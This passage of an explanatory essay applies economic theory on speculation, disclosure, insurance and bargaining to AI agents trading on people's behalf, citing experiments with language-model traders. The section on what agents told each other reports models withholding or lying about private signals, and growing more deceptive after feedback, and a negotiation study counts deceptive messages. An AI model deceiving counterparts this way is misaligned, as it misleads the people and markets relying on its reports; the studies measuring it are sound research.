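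The thinking between messages is much harder. To interpret an announcement exactly, Carly has to consider everything Bob might have seen and what he would have said in each case. Aaronson gives a method for agents with limited computing power to imitate perfect reasoners, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, where ε is the tolerance. For a tolerance of 10 cents, 1/ε⁶ is a million, so the number of steps could have hundreds of thousands of digits.

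Agents can stop trading before they agree exactly. If their estimates differ by one cent and the exchange charges two, neither can expect to profit from a bet.

Limited reasoning can also produce bets directly. Galanis cites a 1989 result by Geanakoplos that agents with a common prior may still trade if they process information incorrectly. For example, they may react to bad news but learn nothing from its absence. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) constructs a speculative trade between agents who have a common prior but are unaware of some possibilities.

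### Does equal computing power create trade?

Li and Deng (2025) argue in *Will AI Trade?* that agents with slightly different computing power will not trade, while agents with identical power may.

In the model, two agents play a simple game repeatedly, and each commits at the start to a sequence of moves that eventually repeats. An agent's computing power is the exact length that the repeating part must have, so an agent of power 3 has to repeat a pattern of three moves. Each agent's score is its average payoff per round over the long run.

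Li and Deng's main example is Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins if the two match. Suppose the first player repeats heads-tails and the second repeats heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, each move in one pattern meets each move in the other exactly once, so neither player can exploit the timing of the other's moves. The first player wins three of the six rounds. The best it could do is always show tails, which would win four, a gain of 1/6 per round. With longer patterns, the players can make this possible gain as small as they like. Li and Deng prove that two agents can approach an equilibrium this way in every finite two-player game, provided their powers stay close but always differ.

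If both patterns have the same length, they line up in every round. One player wins at most half the time and could switch to the pattern that wins every round. That player would always gain at least 1/2 by switching, so the agents never approach an equilibrium.

Li and Deng then wrongly equate equilibrium with no trade, and the lack of equilibrium with trade. The laptop negotiation has some equilibria in which the laptop is sold and others in which it isn't, so whether agents are in equilibrium doesn't determine whether they trade. Matching Pennies has no asset, price or private information, and its players cannot decline to play, whereas the no-trade theorem depends on a trader's freedom to refuse. Li and Deng describe the failure to reach equilibrium as "persistent strategic adjustments", but their agents choose their sequences at the start and never adjust them.

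The contrast between agents with identical and slightly different computing power also depends on the rule that they must use all of it. When Li and Deng let agents play shorter patterns, Matching Pennies has no equilibrium at any combination of powers, and one player can always gain at least 1/3. An agent that can draw random numbers also isn't confined to repeating patterns. Li and Deng's warning that a race for computing power could stop market trading therefore has little support. They do show that a counterpart can exploit an agent with predictable moves by staying synchronized with it.

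### AI agents in a prediction market

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can do the reasoning that the no-trade theorem requires, in this case inferring each other's private signals from a market price. Three agents, each with £1,000, took turns trading tickets that paid £1 if the answer to a question was Yes. The three agents' signals combined always settled the answer. An automated market maker took the other side of every trade and could lose money, so the theorem did not rule out trading.

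Galanis used four puzzles of increasing difficulty and varied the number of rounds, the starting price and whether agents could post public comments. Some agents were prompted to maximise their payoff in the current round, and others their total payoff over all rounds. The first wave, in January 2026, consisted of 1,772 markets with eight models.

In theory, rational traders would bring the price to the true value in all four puzzles. In the median market, the price of the right answer reached nearly £1 in the two easier puzzles but only 73p in the third. In the hardest it stayed at 50p, which gives no information about whether the answer is right.

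The hardest puzzle has three facts, A, B and C, and a ticket that pays £1 if exactly two are true. All three are true, so the ticket is worthless, but each trader knows about only two of them. Trader 1 knows that B and C are true but not whether A is, and sets the price at 50p. Trader 2 knows that A and C are true and leaves the price there. Trader 3 knows that A and B are true and can now work out whether C is. If C were false, trader 2 would have inferred that B was true, because trader 1 would have set the price at zero if B and C were both false. Trader 2 would then have known that exactly two facts were true and raised the price to £1. Trader 2 left it at 50p, so C must be true.

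In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest models at the time. This table gives the share of markets that ended within 10p of the true value:

| Puzzle | Four strongest teams, January | Frontier teams, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The April models did better on all but the hardest puzzle, where two thirds of their markets ended near 50p. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

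The trading volumes are more direct evidence about speculation. Traders who looked only one round ahead and reasoned perfectly would trade about 1,100 shares per market over three rounds, then stop because the price would have revealed everything. The January agents traded 1,859 on average, and they traded more when they had more time. Six-round markets had 543 more shares traded than three-round markets, and nine-round markets had 1,038 more. The average agent lost £46, when perfect play would have earned it £25. The April models traded 1,105 shares on average, almost exactly as many as the ideal traders. The close match is partly luck, since the ideal volume depends on how near to £1 Galanis lets those traders push the price, but the drop from January does suggest that better models make fewer pointless trades.

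An agent's profit rose by about £14 for each extra point its model scored on a capability index, and fell by about £11 for each extra point in the average score in its market. A capable agent that expects to meet weaker ones therefore has a good reason to speculate. The no-trade theorem rules out this case by assuming that everyone knows that everyone is rational.

### What the agents told each other

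Prompting agents to think about later rounds did not make prices more accurate. Theory predicts no effect, because prices should reach the true value either way, but the prompt also barely changed what the agents wrote. Allowing public comments made no difference to accuracy either.

The agents did hold information back. Their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments 40. Galanis had another model judge whether each comment revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or lied about it. Agents were most guarded in round 1 and most honest in rounds 3, 6 and 9. Two results count against the explanation that agents planned to hide their signals until the last round, when revealing them could no longer hurt them. Agents also became more honest in round 6 of nine-round markets, when everyone still had a turn left. And the first two traders were hardly more honest on their own last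 turns, which came before the final round, than on earlier ones. The prompt mentioned three, six and nine as possible market lengths, so the agents may have been reacting to the numbers rather than planning ahead. The third trader always moved in these rounds, so a habit of that trader could also explain the pattern.

Galanis told a second wave of agents what had happened in the first, including that comments had not affected accuracy. These agents became more deceptive, and their prices did not improve.

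### How people compare

People have similar limits. Galanis cites an experiment by Kneeland (2015) in which 93% of participants acted rationally, but only 22% could reason through four levels of beliefs about others' beliefs.

Angrisani, Guarino, Huck and Larson tested the no-trade theorem on people more directly in *No-Trade in the Laboratory* (2011). Participants received private clues about an asset's value and named prices at which they would buy and sell. When trade could create no value, they still traded at first, but they came closer to not trading as they gained experience. Galanis's second wave of agents received only a summary of other agents' markets, which teaches less than repeatedly losing one's own money. An agent that keeps a record of its own losses might learn as people do.

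### Copies that trade with each other

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) studied markets that nearly met the theorem's conditions. In many of them, all twenty traders were copies of the same model. Each started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and everyone knew that a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. With interest at 5%, a share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. No trader had private information, so they had almost no reason to trade.

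The agents still traded, and they traded more when their price forecasts were further apart. The forecasts followed recent price changes instead of the share's known value, and the agents tended to sell shares that had risen above what they had paid. Chance gave the copies different trading histories, which gave them different reasons to buy and sell. The link between disagreement and volume comes from pooled data that include markets with two models, so it doesn't show how much copies of one model trade.

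Prices differed greatly between models. In markets of Llama 3.1 70B agents, the price typically missed the true value of 14 by more than 10, while in markets of the newer Llama 3.3 70B it was almost exactly right. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) had earlier found that models priced shares near their true value in a setting where people produce bubbles.

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models in an experiment in which six participants forecast the price of an asset and their forecasts determine that price. The agents didn't trade, so the experiment measures speculative beliefs rather than trading volume. The asset was worth 60, and copies of Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly that. Copies of five other models produced bubbles in some or all of their runs. Human groups produced bubbles in five of six runs.

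When Saxena and colleagues put six different models together, bubbles formed about half the time, although only two of the six formed them among copies of themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash was placed with five agents that followed trends, it stopped forecasting the correct price of 60 and began predicting what the others would forecast. It earned more than they did. So an agent that prices an asset correctly among its copies may rationally speculate when it is grouped with different agents.

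Evidence on herding, where traders copy each other instead of using their own information, is mixed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a herding experiment first run on finance professionals. The models followed their own private signal 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Agents prompted to maximise profit copied more, sometimes unprofitably. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites another experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. It notes that nobody has tested whether copying or relying on private information dominates in live markets.

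Agents that herd less may still speculate just as much. An agent that sticks to its own signal may be ignoring what other agents' trades reveal, and the no-trade theorem depends on traders taking that information into account.

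## What does shared information do to insurance and to the sale of goods of unknown quality?

Unlike a bet, insurance and the sale of used goods create value, and shared information can affect them in opposite ways. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both read a laptop's diagnostic log before agreeing to a deal, the buyer no longer has to fear a hidden fault, so a sale that would otherwise have failed may go through. But the same log can make it impossible to insure the laptop against the cost of repairs.

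### Insurance that information destroys

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that more information can harm two agents that need a contract with each other. An agent that decides alone doesn't face this risk because, as Erdogan and colleagues note, it can still do whatever it would have done without the information.

A simple version of the argument has two farms. The first will earn $90 if the summer is wet and $10 if it is dry, and the second will earn the reverse. Wet and dry summers are equally likely. Each owner has *logarithmic utility*: an income of x dollars is worth ln x to the owner, so going from $10 to $20 matters as much as going from $45 to $90. If the owners' agents agree to pool the harvests, each farm gets $50 whatever the weather.

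Now suppose that a perfect forecast comes out before the agents sign. The farm that is about to earn $90 has no reason to share, so there is no contract. Before the forecast, each owner therefore faces an even chance of $90 or $10:

½ ln 90 + ½ ln 10 = ln √900 = ln 30

Each owner values this gamble the same as a sure $30. The forecast leaves each owner worse off by the equivalent of $20, although the two farms together still earn $100. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of such people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading.

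If the agents sign first, the forecast does no harm, because they learn from it only which farm will pay $40. The loss of insurance, known as the *Hirshleifer effect*, thus depends on whether the agents see the forecast before or after they sign. The contract must also be binding. A cancellation period, which protects firms from their agents' mistakes, would let the luckier farm back out after seeing the forecast.

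Hirshleifer made an exception for information that people can use to produce more. In the earlier laptop example, the buyer had a one-in-ten chance of a $300 repair and would pay $45 for cover, which the seller would provide for $35. Suppose replacing a board that will fail costs only $150 if done early. A diagnosis before signing still ends the insurance, but the buyer now faces a one-in-ten chance of a $150 bill. Avoiding that risk is worth at most $22.50 to a risk-averse buyer, so the buyer is better off than with a $35 policy. The agents would do better still to sign first and read the diagnosis afterwards, because the insurer could then replace failing boards early and charge less.

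### Goods that nobody can sell

"The Market for 'Lemons'" (Akerlof 1970) describes a problem that arises when buyers have too little information. Its example is used cars, but the same reasoning applies to laptops. In this version, a laptop's quality q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only the seller knows it. The laptop is worth q thousand dollars to its seller and 1.5q thousand dollars to a buyer, so every laptop ought to be sold.

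At a price of p, sellers offer only the laptops with q below p. The average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. At $600, for example, buyers would get laptops worth $450 to them on average. If they offer $450 instead, sellers withdraw the laptops with q above $450, and the rest are worth about $338 to buyers on average. At any price, buyers would lose an average of a quarter of what they paid, so no laptop sells.

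If buyers can see q, each laptop sells for a price between q and 1.5q. These sales create an average surplus of $250 per laptop, all of which was lost when quality was hidden.

As in the no-trade theorem, a seller's willingness to sell is bad news about the item's value. Here the sale would create value, but not enough to offset the bad news. If laptops were worth more than twice as much to buyers as to sellers, all the laptops would sell even with quality hidden.

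Akerlof points out that a buyer's ignorance doesn't prevent trade if the seller knows equally little. An untested laptop is worth $500 on average to a seller who knows nothing about its condition and $750 to an equally uninformed buyer, so they can agree on a price in between. A seller's agent could therefore make the sale possible by proving that neither it nor its owner had ever learned the laptop's condition.

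Partial disclosure can recover much of the loss. Suppose an inspector puts a badge on every laptop with q above 0.5. Badged laptops are worth an average of $1,125 to buyers, and all their sellers will accept $1,000, so they all sell. The unbadged laptops still don't sell, but the badge recovers three-quarters of the total surplus. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI systems of unknown quality, similarly predicts that a simple badge would reduce harmful choices if it reliably marked the inaccurate systems.

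Hidden information can harm insurance too. Akerlof describes health insurance for people over 65, who often know their own health better than an insurer does. As the premium rises, healthier people drop out, which raises the cost of covering the rest, until perhaps nobody can buy a policy. In a 1956 survey, hospital insurance covered 63% of Americans aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. So insurance works best when neither side knows who will have the loss, and it can fail if one or both sides find out before signing.

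### Why sellers who can prove quality disclose it

Sellers may reveal quality without being forced to. If they can prove it at no cost, the owner of the best laptop will do so, because a silent seller gets only the price of an average laptop. The average quality among the silent sellers then falls, so the owner of the next best laptop gains by proving its quality too. This *unravelling* continues until only the owner of the worst laptop has nothing to gain from disclosure.

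Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, shows that voluntary disclosure works even with a single seller whom the buyer has never met. In one example, the seller has a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. He may withhold part of the truth but can't lie. If he says that there are at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, she should assume that the box is empty. His best policy is therefore to tell her the exact number. On this argument, a marketplace for AI agents would need to let sellers prove their claims, but wouldn't need to make disclosure compulsory.

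Voluntary disclosure can also cause the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose laptop owners can test their circuit boards before they buy repair insurance. Owners whose boards pass will show the result to get a lower premium, and the insurer will then assume that anyone who shows nothing has a board that will fail. The insurance disappears, although before the tests every owner would have preferred that nobody could show a result. To keep the insurance, owners would need to sign contracts before testing or have a rule that stops insurers from using the results.

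### Why sellers may still stay silent

Unravelling requires that quality be easy to prove. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers, but would have to give a patient four years of medical training to explain how. A buyer's agent that can read technical records could make this kind of disclosure much easier, if it can tell that the records are genuine.

The buyer also has to know that the seller is informed. Suppose that half the sellers in Akerlof's market have tested their laptops and can prove the result, while the other half know nothing and can't prove that they know nothing. Suppose also that buyers pay whatever they expect a laptop to be worth to them. Tested sellers with poor results can now pass as untested. If those with q below t stay silent, the average quality of the silent sellers' laptops must itself equal t, because a seller at the threshold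 gains nothing either way:

t = (½ × ½ + ½ × t × t/2) / (½ + ½ × t)

The solution is t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Tested sellers below that level say nothing and get about $621, the same as untested sellers. They could no longer pass as untested if a log recorded whether a test had taken place, even without the result, because buyers could then treat a tested seller's silence as a sign of low quality.

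In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version of the unravelling result for a salesman with many facts about a product. The result requires that the buyer can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k facts. The salesman then reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of these. An AI agent can read far more facts than a person, which should leave sellers less room to choose which facts to report.

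But the buyer's agent must be willing to read them. Milgrom's model has another equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom dismissed this equilibrium as unnatural because no sensible buyer would ignore precise and relevant evidence. A firm might still order its agent to ignore everything a seller sends, to protect the agent from manipulation, and the firm would then lose the benefits of disclosure.

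People don't always draw the right conclusion from silence. In the experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, correctly expecting that many receivers would not be sceptical enough when nothing was disclosed. Receivers kept making this mistake when they had no repeated feedback.

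*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) provides related evidence from language models bargaining in supply chains. Each buyer had a private type, low or high, and low types had more reason to reveal theirs. On average, low types truthfully disclosed their type 52.1% of the time and high types 48.2%. Deceptive messages were rare, at 1.4% for low types and 4.0% for high types. Low types disclosed more often, as theory predicts, but the difference was so small that a seller could learn almost nothing from a buyer's silence. The rates are approximate because another language model classified the messages. Full unravelling wasn't to be expected, since buyers could lie.

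### Warranties

A seller who can't prove quality can still promise to pay if the product fails. Suppose a working laptop is worth $600 to a buyer and a failed board costs $300 to repair. A shop sells thousands of laptops, so it cares only about its average costs. It knows whether its boards have a 10% or a 40% chance of failing, but the buyer doesn't.

With a full warranty, the buyer will pay $600 whether the shop's boards are good or bad. The shop keeps $570 on average if they are good and $480 if they are bad. If it instead offers the laptop for $550 without a warranty, the buyer can infer that the boards are bad, because a shop with good boards would make more by selling with a warranty. A laptop with a 40% chance of failure and no warranty is worth at most $480 to her, so she refuses. Grossman proves that the seller will therefore offer a full warranty, whatever the quality.

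A warranty solves the problem of hidden quality without destroying the insurance. The buyer doesn't need to know the condition of the laptop's board before signing, and if the board fails later, the shop bears the cost. The basic argument assumes that the buyer can't affect the chance of failure, but an owner with full cover has less reason to be careful. An agent could help with this problem by recording how its owner uses the laptop.

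### Who pays to learn?

The cases so far assumed that the information already existed or was free to obtain. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) asked what happens when someone has to pay for it in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*.

Suppose it costs $10 to find out whether a debtor is in trouble, and an agent could earn $30 by trading on the answer before others learn it. If the market price immediately reveals what the agent found, everyone else gets the information for free and the agent has wasted $10. Every agent would then rather wait for another to pay. But if they all wait, the price reveals nothing and any one of them could gain $20 by paying, so there is no stable outcome.

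Grossman and Stiglitz's solution is that prices reveal information only partly. In their model, the supply of an asset varies at random, so traders who haven't paid can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage. Traders buy information until the extra profit only just covers its cost. If some but not all of them pay, the share of the learnable variation in the asset's return that the price fails to reveal is

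(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where a measures the traders' aversion to risk, c is the cost of the information, and n compares how much of the variation traders can learn with how much nobody can. If ac is 0.05 and n is 1, the price hides about 10.5% of what traders could learn. Halving the cost reduces this to about 5%. The amount of random variation in supply doesn't appear in the formula, because more of it makes information more profitable and draws in just enough informed traders to cancel its effect. If it disappears altogether, so does the equilibrium.

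Cheap information can also reduce trade. When nearly all traders are informed, they have similar beliefs and little reason to trade with each other. Grossman and Stiglitz suggest that a market that is costly to run might then close.

AI agents that can read each other's records can learn a finding directly instead of inferring it from prices, so an agent that paid for the finding could lose its advantage at once. Selling the finding is difficult, because a buyer who has seen enough to judge it may no longer need to pay. Arrow identified this problem, and sealed computing hardware might ease it. The agent could instead trade first and publish afterwards. Hirshleifer observed that an informed trader who has taken a position wants the news to spread, because that moves the price. He suggested that Eli Whitney, who spent years defending his cotton gin patent with little success, could have speculated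 on cotton and the land that grew it. But an inventor has limited capital, and many other things affect the price of cotton.

Delaying others' access to new findings would preserve some reward for learning, but the reward can easily be too large. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have either 200 or 80 next year, depending on the weather. An agent that alone knew the weather in advance could trade on it and gain the equivalent of about 40% more corn in both years. If it also speculated on how prices would change when the news came out, it would gain the equivalent of nearly twice as much corn. If everyone knew the weather in advance, nobody would gain, because there would be no more corn to share.

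Different beliefs make overspending on information worse. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to stage and produces $5 worth of useful knowledge about which horse is fastest. No owner would pay for it alone, but several owners who each expect to win $90 in bets might share the cost. AI agents with different priors could likewise pay for tests mainly to settle their bets. Little would be lost if transparency made such tests unprofitable, but people would lose useful information if agents also stopped paying for tests that show what to plant or which circuit boards to replace.

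## Do bargainers reach more deals when each knows what the deal is worth to the other?

A laptop's condition affects what it is worth to any owner, but a reservation price is specific to one buyer or seller. Hidden reservation prices can also prevent a sale, because each side has a reason to misstate its own. A buyer who would pay up to $600 hopes to pay less, and a seller who would take as little as $400 hopes to get more. If both hold out too long, they lose a sale that would have benefited both.

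### Why better rules cannot solve the problem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any rules of bargaining could prevent such losses. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one item. Each side knows its own value and treats the other's as a random draw from a known range. The two draws are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile. Both sides are risk-neutral. Under these conditions, no rules can combine all of the following:

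- *Truth-telling*: neither side expects to gain by misreporting its value.
- *Voluntary participation*: neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
- *A balanced budget*: the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.
- *Full efficiency*: the item changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

Despite the first requirement, the theorem covers every form of haggling, including those in which people bluff. A mediator could ask both sides for their values and then bluff for them exactly as they would have done themselves. Anyone with a reason to lie to this mediator would also have had a reason to bluff differently in the original negotiation.

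A simple case shows why the four requirements conflict. Suppose a laptop is worth v to the buyer and c to the seller, in thousands of dollars, and each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the rules are efficient, a buyer with value v gets the laptop whenever c is below v, which happens with probability v. A buyer with a slightly higher value, v + e, could claim to have value v. He would then gain e more than the first buyer each time the sale went through, or ev more on average. To keep him honest, the rules must make his expected gain at least ev higher than the first buyer's. Adding up these steps from a value of zero shows that a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2. By the same reasoning, a seller with value c must expect to gain at least (1 − c)²/2.

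Averaged over all possible values, each of these amounts is 1/6, or $167. But efficient trade also creates an average surplus of only $167. The rules would have to give the two sides a total of $333 per meeting on average, so an outsider would have to pay the difference.

Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, prove the general theorem by tracing where that money goes. They have the buyer pay the seller's reported cost and the seller receive the buyer's reported value, so neither side's report affects its own price and neither gains by lying. But if the buyer reports $600 and the seller $400, the buyer pays $400 and the seller receives $600, leaving a $200 shortfall. Entry fees can't cover it, because a buyer with almost no chance of trading would stay away rather than pay one.

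### When hidden values do no harm

If everyone knows that the seller's minimum is at most $450 and the buyer's maximum is at least $500, both can accept a fixed price of $475 without revealing anything. Agents therefore don't need to know each other's exact limits, as long as they know a price that suits both. A third party's confirmation that the buyer's limit is above the seller's would help less, because the agents would still have to find such a price.

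Efficient trade may also be possible if the two values are correlated, or if each agent is unsure only about how much the other loses from delay. Garratt and Pycia (2014) show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that it can be possible when people would pay more for the item if they were richer, a case that Myerson and Satterthwaite's assumptions exclude.

Shared ownership reduces the temptation to misstate a value. If two firms own a machine together and one will buy the other out, neither knows whether it will be the buyer or the seller. Ausubel and colleagues report that, when values are evenly spread, an efficient buyout is possible as long as neither firm owns more than about 79% of the machine.

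The problem also shrinks quickly as more traders join. In a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, having ten times as many traders cuts the loss to roughly a hundredth, according to work that Ausubel and colleagues cite. Visible reservation prices should therefore matter most when two agents negotiate alone.

### How much trade is lost

Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) analyses a single round of sealed offers under the midpoint rule described earlier, where neither side knows the other's limit.

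Suppose again that both values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A buyer who raises his bid by a dollar wins a few more sales, each worth v − b to him, where b is his bid. But he also pays 50 cents more on every sale he would have made anyway. If the sellers' asks are spread evenly upwards from 1/4, the two effects balance when

v − b = ½(b − 1/4), which gives b = (2/3)v + 1/12

The seller faces the same trade-off in reverse and asks (2/3)c + 1/4. These asks start at 1/4 and are evenly spread, as the buyer assumed, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

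The bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's limit v exceeds the seller's limit c by at least 1/4, or $250. A buyer with a limit of $600 bids $483, and a seller with a limit of $400 asks $517, so they make no deal and lose a $200 surplus. If the seller's limit were $300, she would ask $450 and the laptop would sell for about $467.

The laptop is worth more to the buyer than to the seller in half of all meetings, but it sells in only 9/32 of them, so 44% of worthwhile sales fail. The average gain per meeting is $141 out of a possible $167, or 84%. The other 16% is a smaller share than the 44% of sales lost because the failed sales would have created $119 on average, compared with $500 for the successful ones.

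Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other bargaining rules can do better than 84% in this case. Agents may well do worse. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) prove in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* that auctions of this kind can have many equilibria. The limit also depends on how values are distributed. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) cite an upper bound of about 74% from a related model in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*.

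For comparison, a marketplace could fix the price at $500 and let each side accept or refuse it. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains when the median cost is below the median value. With evenly spread values, a price of $500 loses only a quarter.

A broker that controls access to the market would prevent more deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that its most profitable policy is to allow a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $500. If the buyer values the item at $900 and the seller values it at $300, the broker charges the buyer $800, pays the seller $400 and keeps $400.

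| Rules, with values hidden | Gap needed for a sale | Worthwhile sales made | Possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed offers, best equilibrium | $250 | 56% | 84% |
| Fixed price of $500 | None, but $500 must lie between the two values | 50% | 75% |
| Most profitable broker | $500 | 25% | 50% |

The 84% also depends on the agents being willing to walk away. When the $600 buyer and the $400 seller fail to trade, each can work out the other's limit from their offer and see that a deal was possible. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that this happens in 7/32 of meetings. The agents would then want to try again, but if they had expected a second chance, they would have made different first offers.

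### Visible values and offers in turn

If both agents can see both reservation prices, they have nothing to misreport and only have to agree on how to divide the surplus. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players who take turns proposing a division until one accepts. Each round of delay multiplies a deal's value to a player by a fraction δ, the player's *discount factor*, which is close to 1 for a patient player. Rubinstein considered only equilibria without empty threats, in which each player's strategy remains the best one at every point in the negotiation.

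Suppose both agents have the same δ. The agent making the offer asks for a share x and leaves the other 1 − x. The other could refuse and ask for x itself in the next round, which is worth δx to it now. The first agent therefore offers just enough to prevent that:

1 − x = δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ)

If δ is 0.9, the first agent gets about 53%. A seller who goes first in the laptop negotiation asks for $505, and the buyer accepts at once.

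If the discount factors are different, the first agent's share is

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

Here δ₁ is the discount factor of the agent that makes the first offer, and δ₂ is the other agent's. If the seller's discount factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.8, the seller gets 71% of the surplus by going first and 64% by going second, so patience matters more here than who starts.

If each round instead costs a fixed amount, such as a fee for computing, a small difference between the agents' costs could decide the entire division. Suppose a round costs the seller's agent $1 and the buyer's agent $2, and that the seller's agent would get y dollars if it made the offer in some later round. One round earlier, the buyer's agent needs to offer only y − 1, because waiting would cost the seller's agent $1. One round before that, the seller's agent can use the buyer's higher cost to ask for y + 1. Its share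 grows by $1 with every two rounds of this reasoning, until it takes the whole $200 when it goes first. If the buyer's agent goes first, it keeps only $1.

Rubinstein also assumed that players can divide money as finely as they like. *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit* (van Damme, Selten and Winter, 1989) shows that if money has a smallest unit, such as a cent, and offers follow each other quickly enough, every division is an equilibrium. Suppose both agents expect the seller to get $150 of the $200, and the buyer's agent offers her $149.99. Her agent refuses, because at an interest rate of 10% a year, waiting one second for the next offer costs her far less than a cent. The same reasoning stops the seller's agent from asking for a cent more, and it applies to any other division the agents expect.

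This holds for any amount on which one round's interest is less than a cent. With a day between offers, the limit is $36.50; with a minute, $52,576; and with a second, about $3.2 million. Long delays are then possible in equilibrium too. Van Damme and colleagues doubt that interest of less than a cent influences real bargainers, but the result means that Rubinstein's formula can't be relied on to predict how perfectly rational software that bargains quickly would divide a surplus.

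*Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* shows that fully rational and informed players may also take a long time to agree if their income during the dispute depends on how they behave, as when a supplier works slowly under an old contract.

### Visible values and simultaneous offers

In the sealed-offer auction, agents who can see each other's values still have to coordinate their offers. In the earlier laptop example, the agents are in equilibrium if they both name the same price anywhere from $400 to $600, but also if the buyer bids $0 and the seller asks $1,000, which produces no deal.

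Some equilibria lie between these extremes. Suppose the buyer's agent bids either $450 or $550 with equal probability, and the seller's agent chooses its ask in the same way. A bid of $450 succeeds half the time and saves the buyer $150 when it does, for an average gain of $75. A bid of $550 always succeeds, at a price of $500 or $550, and also gains $75 on average. No other bid does better, and the same reasoning applies to the seller's agent. Yet a quarter of the time the bid is $450, the ask is $550, and the laptop doesn't sell. If the two prices are $420 and $580 instead, the buyer's agent must bid $420 and the seller's agent must ask $580 80% of the time to keep each other indifferent between the two prices, and 64% of sales fail.

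Bargainers who see each other's values can miss a sale they would have made with those values hidden. A buyer who will pay up to $600 and a seller who will accept as little as $300 always trade in the best hidden-value equilibrium, but they could fail to trade if they see each other's limits and both try to exploit them. Erdogan and colleagues found that some language models made fewer trades in one-shot auctions under full disclosure.

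A second round of offers doesn't necessarily help. Dekel (1990), in *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*, studied two rounds of simultaneous offers and found an extremely large set of equilibria. To narrow the set, Dekel assumed that players take a refusal to mean that the agent who refused expects to get more in the next round. An immediate agreement then survives only if each side gets more than the entire surplus would be worth to it one round later. If a round of delay reduces the surplus's value by 10%, each side would need more than $180 of the $200, which is impossible. With three rounds, immediate agreement can survive, because the other side can no longer tell from a refusal which round the agent is waiting for.

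Dekel had in mind negotiators who must consult whoever sent them before changing an offer. An AI agent that needs its owner's approval for each concession is in a similar position.

Experience might help agents settle on one price, though two agents that meet only once have no such history. *Stochastic Stability In A Double Auction* finds that, in the long run, the stable equilibria of the visible-value auction come close to a version of the Nash bargaining solution in which one side may have more bargaining power.

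The order of moves also affects the division. In Miettinen and Perea's *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (2015), both players can visibly commit to a share before each round of Rubinstein's game. When commitment costs almost nothing and the negotiation can last long enough, the first proposer and the responder swap the shares they would get without commitment. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the first proposer gets $95 of the $200 instead of $105.

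### When only one side can see

Suppose the seller has no use for the laptop, so her cost is zero, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. She names one final price. If she can see his value, she charges just under it. The laptop always sells, she earns about $500 on average, and the buyer gains almost nothing.

A seller has an item that is worth nothing to her and is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $1,000 to a buyer. If she can't see his value, a price of p (in thousands of dollars) sells with probability 1 − p and earns her p(1 − p) on average. Her best price is $500, which sells half the time. On average, she earns $250, the buyer gains $125, and another $125 is lost because they don't trade when his value is below $500. If she can see his value, she can charge that amount and always sell. This recovers the lost $125, but the seller also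 gets the $125 that the buyer would have gained.

Her advantage comes partly from being able to make the final offer. If the buyer knew that her cost was zero and could make the final offer himself, he would offer almost nothing, and knowing his value wouldn't help her. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite the standard prediction that the better-informed side can capture most of the surplus, but the language models they tested did the opposite.

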